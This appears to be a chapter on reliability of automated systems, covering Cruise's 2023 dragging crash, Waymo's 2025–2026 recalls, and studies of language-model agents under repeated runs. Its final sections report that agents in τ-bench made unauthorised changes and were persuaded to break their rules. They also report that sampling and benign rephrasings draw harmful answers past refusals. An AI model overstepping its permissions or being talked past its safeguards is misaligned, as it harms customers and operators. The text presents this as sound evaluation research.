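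The policy chose the action that its designers intended for a side impact, and Exponent's account describes no random draw, so removing randomness would not have helped. Exponent also found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In the terms of the previous sections, the collision detector was not an independent monitor, because it depended on the same tracking that had lost the woman, and the pullover was not a safe takeover, because she was under the car.

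### How much of the record comes from Cruise

Cruise told journalists that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact, and kept saying so after its managers knew that the taxi had moved again to pull over. Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, left out the dragging. The third report, a month after the crash, included it.

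Exponent had access to the taxi's data and Cruise's engineers, but says it cannot guarantee that the material was complete. Koopman recommends assuming that both published reports present the company as favourably as possible. The findings that count against Cruise, such as the map error and the legs visible on camera, are therefore more reliable than the conclusion that the first impact may have been unavoidable.

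### How the software chose between stopping and pulling over

On 2 November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's response to a collision depended on factors such as the other road users involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was.

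Treating side impacts differently from frontal ones seems reasonable, because someone hit by the front bumper may end up under the car, whereas a cyclist who brushes against a door is more likely to be beside it. If the cyclist is clear of the wheels, moving to the kerb gets the taxi out of the way of other traffic and any ambulance.

Pulling over is often the better choice for other reasons too. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that people do not usually consider it safe to stop in a motorway traffic lane, because other vehicles approach so much faster. Stopping on the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. City traffic is slower, but a stationary car can still block a bus or a fire engine.

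*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) lists an earlier incident in 2023 in which about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. The city's transport agency had also complained of repeated unplanned stops that held up buses and streetcars. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged Cruise's designers to make the cars move away quickly after a collision.

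To find out how often the fault might recur, Cruise searched its driving records and ran simulations for about three weeks. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 39% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one per 100 million. The crash therefore fits the higher rate better, although one event is very little evidence.

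The estimated rate is low for a single car, but all 950 cars in the fleet had the same defect. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, that rate would imply between one such collision every two years and about five a year across the fleet. On 3 October, engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Senior managers decided against it, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". Cruise paused its driverless cars on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit.

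Cruise responded with a software update and reported that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. It had installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to service.

The recall report does not explain whether the update made the software better at locating an impact or just made the car stay still more often. Locating impacts better would correct this misreading, while staying still more often would also protect people from misreadings that nobody had found yet, but it would block more lanes. As with Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash, success on the original collision doesn't show which change produced it or how well it would work in other collisions.

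### Koopman's case against moving

Koopman points out that, despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" as SAE International defines it doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible. The risk need not even be acceptable. A car that pulls up to the kerb can satisfy the definition even if it injured someone on the way there.

Koopman also argues that after a collision, people and objects may be in unusual positions, some of them too close to the car for its sensors to detect. A system that works well in ordinary traffic may then perceive the scene poorly when it has to decide whether to move. He concludes that the car should stay still until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be underneath, and should wait briefly for remote staff to look.

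Remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. If the taxi had stayed still for a few more seconds, they could have seen the scene before it moved.

It is less certain that the remote operators would have understood what they saw. One operator reported seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, a good reason to keep the taxi still. But Cruise classed the crash as minor until 11:31 p.m., two hours after it happened. The Quinn Emanuel report attributes the "minor collision" description to the remote team, but Koopman notes that it never properly explains this. He also argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging, though the Tempe crash showed that a person in the driver's seat may not be watching.

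Other writers share his doubts about the definition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well. That would rule out a blind stop, but it would not clearly rule out Cruise's pullover, because the taxi did analyse its surroundings and got them wrong. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, calls for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

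According to DGITM (2022), a French government transport directorate, European rules require an automated vehicle to be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after a crash. It can resume operation only after an on-board or remote operator approves. This requirement might not have protected the woman in San Francisco, because the pullover was itself the minimal risk manoeuvre and the taxi could have dragged her before it needed approval.

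### Would staying put always be safer?

Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping is not the same as safety, and their list of blocked streets and delayed emergency vehicles supports this. The list doesn't show how often stopping is the wrong choice, because they collected incidents in which a vehicle's behaviour had caused trouble, and the news would seldom report a stop that prevented a crash.

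Kröger and Brettin examined the choice more systematically. They listed nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might make a minimal risk manoeuvre, and worked through five of them with small groups of experts, asking at each step what the car and its remote operator could do next. For example, moving a damaged car to the hard shoulder could reduce the danger, but the remote connection might fail on the way or the car might swerve into a faster lane. They found that an operator may sometimes have to choose between two unacceptable risks. These findings come from expert judgement rather than accident data, but they are enough to show that no single response is safe in every state.

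An example with invented numbers shows how much the location matters. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 collisions with something other than a vehicle, a person is under the car and the software has not detected them. Moving off at once seriously injures that person, while waiting ten seconds lets a remote operator notice them. The chance that another vehicle hits the stationary car during those ten seconds and causes an equally serious injury is 1 in 100,000 on a slow city street and 1 in 100 in a motorway lane.

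| Response, over 100,000 collisions | Grave injuries on the city street | Grave injuries on the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Move off at once | 100 | 100 |
| Wait ten seconds | 1 | 1,000 |

Waiting is far safer than moving in the city, but far more dangerous on the motorway. The two are equally good when the chance of being hit during the wait is also 1 in 1,000. People are less likely to be on foot on a motorway, which strengthens the case for moving there.

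The San Francisco crash was close to the first case. The street had a 25 mph limit, and the taxi's software had correctly registered a collision with something that was not a vehicle. A rule that used only those two facts would have kept the taxi still despite the misplaced impact and the faulty map. Cruise's rule also depended on which side of the car had hit the woman and which lane the car was in, so two more errors could affect what the taxi did. A simple fallback is easier to verify and depends on fewer facts that the software could get wrong.

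The simpler rule would sometimes hold up traffic after a harmless bump. The delay would be minor if remote staff answered within seconds, but a lost connection or many simultaneous calls could leave the street blocked. The rule also needs exceptions for places where a stationary car is in immediate danger, such as a railway crossing, and the car must recognise those places correctly.

Staying put also harmed the woman under the taxi, because one of its tyres was resting on her leg when it finally stopped. Firefighters asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was, and freed her with heavy rescue equipment. Stopping there limited her injury and let people who could see her decide what happened next.

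Some of these dilemmas can be avoided before the trip begins. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive on a road where it could not reach an acceptably safe stop, even if it handles that road well when nothing goes wrong.

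## Waymo robotaxis, 2025 and 2026: the same misreading across a fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, restricted its freeway driving three times in 2026 because its cars kept entering lanes that road crews had closed. It also recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses and could move off while a police officer was holding back traffic. Waymo's explanations all concern how the software understood or ranked what was around the car, and none involves a random draw.

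A software recall is a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that a safety defect exists. Waymo owns all its cars and updates them remotely, so they can stay on the road during a recall.

| Recall filed | Situation | Vehicles | Reported events and harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software, in every car by 17 November 2025 |
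| 17 June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries, no collisions listed | Software, in every car by 29 June 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions or injuries | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
| 19 November 2026 | Intersections directed by hand | 4,488 | One collision | Software, completed 6 November 2026 |

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

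American drivers generally have to stop and wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The incident prompted a federal investigation. In the opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators considered earlier incidents likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

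Waymo explained the error in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that stops them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In mid-September 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions made the feature misfire, so a car waiting for a school bus sometimes inferred that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

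The cars had already stopped or were stopping for the bus, so a better bus detector would not have helped. The software misidentified the response the bus required. As with Cruise's pullover after its collision, a manoeuvre meant to keep traffic moving was unsafe in the car's actual situation.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. On 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, Waymo decided to issue a formal recall.

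### Did the school bus fix work?

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept reporting violations, including five after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to The Robot Report. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports 19 violations, which may be the district's total for the school year up to then. Some of the cars involved may not have had the correction yet, since the installation took 12 days.

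On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy works, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, NHTSA stated that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when every car should have had the new software. Slow installation therefore can't explain those incidents.

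At least one of these incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and asked remote staff whether it was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

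In this case the car stopped and requested help, and a person gave the wrong answer, "No". Correcting how the software judges whether the car is in a bus's way would not have changed that. Waymo could still have made the mistake harmless by requiring more than one answer before the car moves. Waiting for the bus to fold in its stop arms would have caused only a short delay, which is far less serious than hitting a child, so a single "No" is weak grounds for driving on.

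Waymo argues that the problem is now under control, mainly on the grounds that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, as Wilson reports. That is some evidence of improvement, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it. NHTSA will have to distinguish violations caused by the original error from those caused by remote staff's mistakes or by any cause Waymo has not found.

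### Driving into closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. A passenger in one of these cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

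Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes for the Bay Area entries: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, or both. The first is a misreading of the situation. In the second, the software recognises the zone but wrongly ranks its danger below another. The filing does not specify how many of the seven cars were affected by each error.

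The June software addressed both. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Slowing down is the most useful protection against errors Waymo hasn't found, because it reduces the harm even after the car has made a mistake. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car in a construction zone. The company began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

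The entries started again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed to three cars that had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates those entries to 5 November.

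It also cited a car that tried to overtake a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a rolling roadblock, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, for instance while someone clears debris ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, but the police blocked it. The police were keeping traffic off the road ahead, which may have made it look clear.

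Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The closed-lane recall followed on 19 November and covers the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

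### Losing sight of the officer

When police officers direct traffic by hand, for example at a big event or when the signals have failed, drivers must follow the officer instead of the lights. According to the summary of the recall notice in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 界面 (Jiemian), the cars stopped correctly for an officer's signal but might not stay stopped. A car that then enters the intersection without permission may hit crossing traffic.

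Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) links the recall to a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

A car that loses sight of an officer directing traffic may be unable to tell whether the officer is behind a lorry or has left. It should wait if the officer is still there and follow the lights again if not. This is another case of the two-state problem, and the remedy is again memory. A car that remembers its last instruction can keep waiting while its view is blocked. It also needs a rule for when that instruction expires, or it might wait at the intersection long after the officer has gone.

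### Why the whole fleet makes the same mistake

In both its 2025 filing and its June 2026 filing, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect. Cars with the same software and similar sensors tend to interpret the same scene in the same way, so if one makes a mistake, others are likely to repeat it. They may not repeat it exactly, because they arrive at different moments and in different traffic.

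Suppose that seven vehicles approach a closed lane and each has a 1% chance of entering it. If they have seven human drivers who err independently, the chance that all seven enter is 1 in 100 trillion. If they belong to a fleet whose vehicles all misread the same 1 closure in 100, the chance is 1 in 100. The average is 0.07 entries per closure either way, so an average error rate can't distinguish the two cases. The difference is large for the road crew, because the fleet's errors all happen at the same closure.

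Shared errors also make the first failure a much better predictor of the next. After one human driver enters the closed lane, the chance that the next unrelated driver does so is still 1%, compared with 100% for the next car in the simplified fleet. An operator should therefore close that stretch of road to all its cars after a single entry, without waiting to find the cause. This prevents repeats only if the cars are far enough apart for the warning to reach the later ones in time.

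A software fix spreads the same way as the original fault. The school bus error came from an update that reached the whole fleet within weeks. If a correction leaves out one type of closure, every car has the same gap.

Engineers can limit this risk by installing an update in a few cars first, but rare errors easily go unnoticed in such a trial. The 12 school bus citations came over about seven weeks. At the fleet's pace, that is roughly 14 million miles, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. A trial on 5% of the fleet would cover 100,000 miles a week, so it would take about 12 weeks on average to produce one citation. Closer monitoring can reveal errors sooner. Waymo found the first known event through its own monitoring three days before the first citation.

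Testing the fix on the road is faster because the whole fleet takes part. If the cars drove 3.6 million miles without a citation, which would take less than two weeks, Waymo could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of its earlier level would take about 18 weeks. Both estimates assume that the cars keep meeting the same range of buses and streets. A thousand correct stops at one bus stop are poor evidence about a bus on a different kind of road, since the cars may succeed at that stop for the same reason each time.

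### When the cars stopped: the San Francisco power cut

The opposite failure came on 20 December 2025, ten days after the school bus recall. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns.

Waymo later explained that a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm this before it crosses. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waited at intersections for a reply, holding up traffic on streets already congested by the power cut. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

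Remote confirmation is a sensible fallback when one car needs it, but a power cut makes many cars request it at once. Suppose an operator plans for ordinary days, when 20 requests arrive a minute, and hires enough staff to answer 30. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes another ten minutes to reach the front.

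Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the load on remote staff, but a car that proceeds more readily also needs to be right more often. The school bus error came from a feature meant to prevent obstruction, and officers may be directing traffic by hand at a dark intersection. Tests that measure only how quickly the cars clear the intersection would miss cases where a car proceeds when it should stop.

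### A low crash rate and a recurring error

Despite these recalls, Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025), reports 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An earlier peer-reviewed paper from the same team, covering 7.1 million miles, put crashes with any reported injury at 0.6 per million miles for Waymo and 2.8 for human drivers.

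The 56.7 million miles were driven up to January 2025, before the release that caused the school bus error and before freeway rides opened to the public, so they can't show how either affected safety. Newer figures come from Waymo. Rivers cites its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives 80% fewer crashes with injuries.

Even an up-to-date crash rate would include few of the errors in the recalls, because nearly all of them ended without a collision. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing adds nothing to the crash statistics, but the same error would endanger a child who was crossing. Regulators therefore have good reason to count violations as well as crashes.

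An example with invented numbers shows how little a serious error can change the average. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, spread evenly, and robotaxis have 20. Now suppose that robotaxis misread the situation on 0.1% of that distance and are ten times as dangerous there as human drivers. Humans would have 0.1 crashes on that part and robotaxis would have 1. The robotaxis' total would rise from 20 to about 21, still 79% fewer than the human total. But the additional crash would hit someone like a child leaving a bus or a worker in a closed lane, for whom robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers.

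The fleet's average crash rate is a reason to let it keep driving in general, because human drivers would otherwise cover many of those miles with more crashes. But it doesn't justify leaving the error unfixed, because fixing it would make the fleet even safer.

### Keeping the cars away from what they misread

If the operator in this example bars the robotaxis from the 0.1% of the distance they misread, and human drivers take over there, the total falls from about 21 crashes to about 20. The restriction removes almost all of the added harm without anyone having to know what is wrong with the software. It is also quick. Waymo imposed its second freeway restriction of 2026 the day after seven cars entered the Bay Area construction zone, whereas the software update didn't start for another four weeks.

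In the harm formula, a restriction lowers the number of times the car meets the situation but does not change its chance of getting it wrong. This fits what happened in 2026, when Waymo's pauses worked while they lasted but the changes made during them were not enough. Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, eased the restriction after operational changes, and had seven entries in May. It then restricted freeways again, changed the software and resumed in June. By October the cars were back in closed lanes.

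Waymo used a similar measure for flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. By 20 April all affected cars had tighter weather limits and new maps, but in May NHTSA still listed the permanent remedy as under development.

Keeping a taxi off the freeway can also shift risk to city streets, where the car meets more pedestrians and intersections. Waymo's record on those streets is good, so the restriction is probably still worthwhile while its cars keep entering work zones.

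The method works best when someone knows in advance where or when the difficult situation will arise. Freeways are on every map, and road agencies know about planned closures beforehand. School buses run at predictable hours, and the Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while the buses were loading and unloading. According to Wilson, Waymo declined to limit its operations near schools at those times. The limit would have meant fewer trips on school days, but it would have protected children from the remote worker's mistake as well as the software's.

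Nobody can map in advance a rolling roadblock or an officer who steps into an intersection after a signal fails. Unless whole categories of road are barred, as in California, the operator has to rely on the car to recognise these situations when it reaches them.

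## The same task run many times by language-model agents

None of the driving failures came from a random draw. Software agents built on language models make many random draws for each action, so misrecognised situations and random actions can both cause failures in a single run.

### How a language model draws an action

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software draws one, and the model computes new probabilities for the next. When the text contains a command, such as a click on a button, a program carries it out and gives the model a new screenshot. The agent is therefore a probabilistic policy. Given the text so far, the probability that it issues a particular command is the product of the probabilities of the command's tokens.

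The software controls how much the draws vary by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. If the model gives "Save" a probability of 90% and "Cancel" 10%, the agent cancels 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 1.2% of the time at 0.5, and about 25% of the time at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

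Even at temperature zero, the same request can produce different answers. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, trace this to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If the model gives "eggs" 50.0% and "butter" 49.9% as the next word of a recipe, a tiny rounding difference can swap their ranking, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

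Joshi and colleagues cite tests in which accuracy varied by ten percentage points or more between runs at temperature zero. Engineers can prevent this by making the computer add numbers in the same order on every run, though this makes the model somewhat slower.

Such a swap, like the coin flip in the two-state problem, is hardly a random action, because the model rates the two words almost equally. If one word leads to success and the other to failure, the model misrated at least one of them.

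### Ten runs of the same task

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop and web software. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on about 36%.

The second figure is a case of pass^k, the probability that k repeated runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. Researchers estimate it from a larger number of runs by calculating the fraction of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If a task succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the task's pass^3 is 29%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises as k increases, while pass^k falls.

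### Bad luck or hard tasks?

In a separate experiment with three runs per task, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in 57.6% of runs. If every task had that same chance, the results of repeated runs would follow from multiplication alone:

| Result | Expected if every task had a 57.6% chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes in three runs | 19% | 45% |
| Ten successes in ten runs | 0.4% | about 36% |
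| At least one success in ten runs | 99.98% | about 78% |

The agent succeeds on every run of a task, or fails on every run, far more often than it would if all tasks had the same chance of success. Failures therefore cluster in particular tasks.

A rough model that sorts tasks into three groups fits both experiments. In the ten-run figures, the agent always succeeds on 36% of tasks, never succeeds on 22%, and has mixed results on the other 42%. To reach 57.6% overall, it must succeed in about half of its runs on the mixed tasks. The model then predicts a pass^3 of about 42%, close to the measured 45%. So chance has a large effect on about two fifths of the tasks and little on the others. The groups are less distinct than they look, because an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task will occasionally succeed in all ten runs.

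Because the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, a user can learn more from a trial run than the average success rate suggests. After one success on a task, the chance that the next two runs both succeed is 79%, compared with 33% if every task had the same chance of success. A task that has failed several times is less likely than average to succeed when repeated.

Clustering alone doesn't prove misrecognition, because the agent may understand the task and the screen but lack the skill to complete the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one thing at a time to find out what makes the results vary.

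### Taking out the randomness

They first removed the random draws from three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the order of the server's arithmetic.

| Model | Single-run success, with random draws | Single-run success, without | pass^3, with random draws | pass^3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 29.3% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 25.9% | 12.5% | 18.0% |
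| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% | 29.0% | 15.2% | 20.5% |

Two models became more reliable and one became less so. All three still succeeded at some tasks on one run and failed at them on another. The same input should now give the same output, so the remaining differences presumably started in the computer, for instance with a page that loaded more slowly.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that an agent without randomness adapts less well to such small variations. An agent that clicks a dead button and sees the same screen again may click it forever, like the walker in the corridor. That could explain the result for Qwen, but the results for the other two models show that it isn't a general rule. Having each agent follow the same plan in every run brought Qwen back to about its original level and gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling.

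Next they made cosmetic changes to the screen. They compared three runs on the usual screen with one run on the usual screen and two on altered ones. Pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 45.4% to 41.6% for GPT-5, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The score of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, hardly changed. The changes affected the observation but not the task-relevant state, so any real drop is a form of misrecognition. The drops are small compared with the gap between succeeding once and succeeding three times.

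### Saying what the task is

Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote each instruction to include whatever the automatic grader would check. One original instruction asked the agent to use Google Scholar to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet. The new version gave the file's location, the address of the right profile and the contents of each column.

With clear instructions, GPT-5's single-run success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and its pass^3, the rate at which it succeeded three times in a row, rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Claude's pass^3 rose from 61.2% to 67.3% and Kimi's from 35.7% to 38.2%.

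Some of the clustered failures were therefore misunderstandings of what the user wanted, which changing the temperature would not correct. However, the size of the gain depends on the graders. A person might have accepted some results that a strict file comparison rejected, and few users can write down every criterion in advance.

An agent can also get the missing information after a failure. Agents could retry up to five times, with either a bare message that the attempt had failed or feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. For GPT-5, pass^3 was 55.7% with the bare message and 63.2% with feedback. A single attempt with clear instructions reached 57.6%, slightly better than retrying with the bare message. Retrying also depends on someone noticing the failure and on the first attempt having done no lasting damage.

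The researchers compared successful and failed earlier runs, wrote a plan from the comparison and refined it once. Starting from the clarified instructions, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. They suspect that the plans left out important steps because Claude often worked through code, whose effects didn't show on the screen.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

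OSWorld covers one kind of agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was the validation portion of GAIA, 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. The second came from τ-bench, where the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

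Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail a fifth of the time.

The outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for every model tested, including the newest. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

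Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can do a task in more ways. Another possible explanation for outcome consistency is that the formula gives a perfect score to a weak model that fails a task all five times. Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure, so it is the better guide for a buyer.

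To measure harm, a language model checked the τ-bench transcripts for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and customers who persuaded the agent to break its rules. It rated the severity of each violation as low, medium or high, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. High-severity violations were rare, and the newest models had the fewest violations overall.

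The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, because an average would hide rare disasters. Suppose one agent never breaks a rule and another does something catastrophic in 1% of its tasks. Their safety scores are 1.00 and 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of the average, that difference would change the total by only 0.0025, which is less than the effect of a trivial difference in consistency.

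The safety score has a milder version of the same problem. The most severe violations count only four times as much as the least severe, so four small errors count as much as one exposure of customers' private data. An operator who considers the exposure a thousand times worse than a small error needs the separate counts.

The sample also limits conclusions about rare violations. If a model had no severe violations in all 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks), and the runs were independent, we could be 95% confident that its severe-violation rate was below about 2.3%. But if violations cluster by task, as failures do on OSWorld, repeated runs add little information, and with only 26 tasks the same confidence level gives an upper limit of about 11%.

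### Easy questions, asked more than once

Newer models do better on simple tasks, but they still make errors when the tasks are repeated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best model reached 92.4% on this stricter measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

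These rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models were likely to get wrong. At least one of five models had to fail each original question within four attempts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A model that has miscounted the mugs can reason correctly from the wrong number. Agents that work from screenshots also depend on visual perception, though the exam didn't test them.

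### What the likeliest answer leaves out

Many safety tests give a model each harmful question once and record its most likely answer. Suppose a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once. Repeating the test at temperature zero will produce a refusal every time, except in rare cases where rounding differences change the answer. But users who get sampled answers will eventually receive the harmful one.

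In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared five models' most likely answers to 313 harmful requests with 10,000 answers per request sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
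| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The usual test rates Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe, but repeated draws put them ten points apart.

The language model that judged the answers may have wrongly flagged some safe ones as harmful, a weakness that Angell and colleagues acknowledge. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe requests would show at least one "harmful" answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge is usually more accurate than that, but it could be less accurate on another model's style of answer.

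Running the model at temperature zero for users would remove most of these rare draws. But as Joshi and colleagues point out, any harmful answer that remained would repeat reliably, so anyone who found a wording that produced it could use it again. Such wordings can be simple. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28%. The request's meaning had not changed, so the model had failed to recognise it as one it should refuse. Such misrecognition can make a harmful answer millions of times more likely, though a random draw still decides whether a particular user gets it.

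### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a company wants to show that an agent's failure rate is below q, for example one in 10,000. By the formula from the cliff walk, an agent that fails at exactly that rate still has about a 37% chance of completing 1/q runs without a failure, so such a result is weak evidence that the rate is lower. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 3/q runs, or 30,000 in this example. At ten minutes each, the runs would take one computer about seven months.

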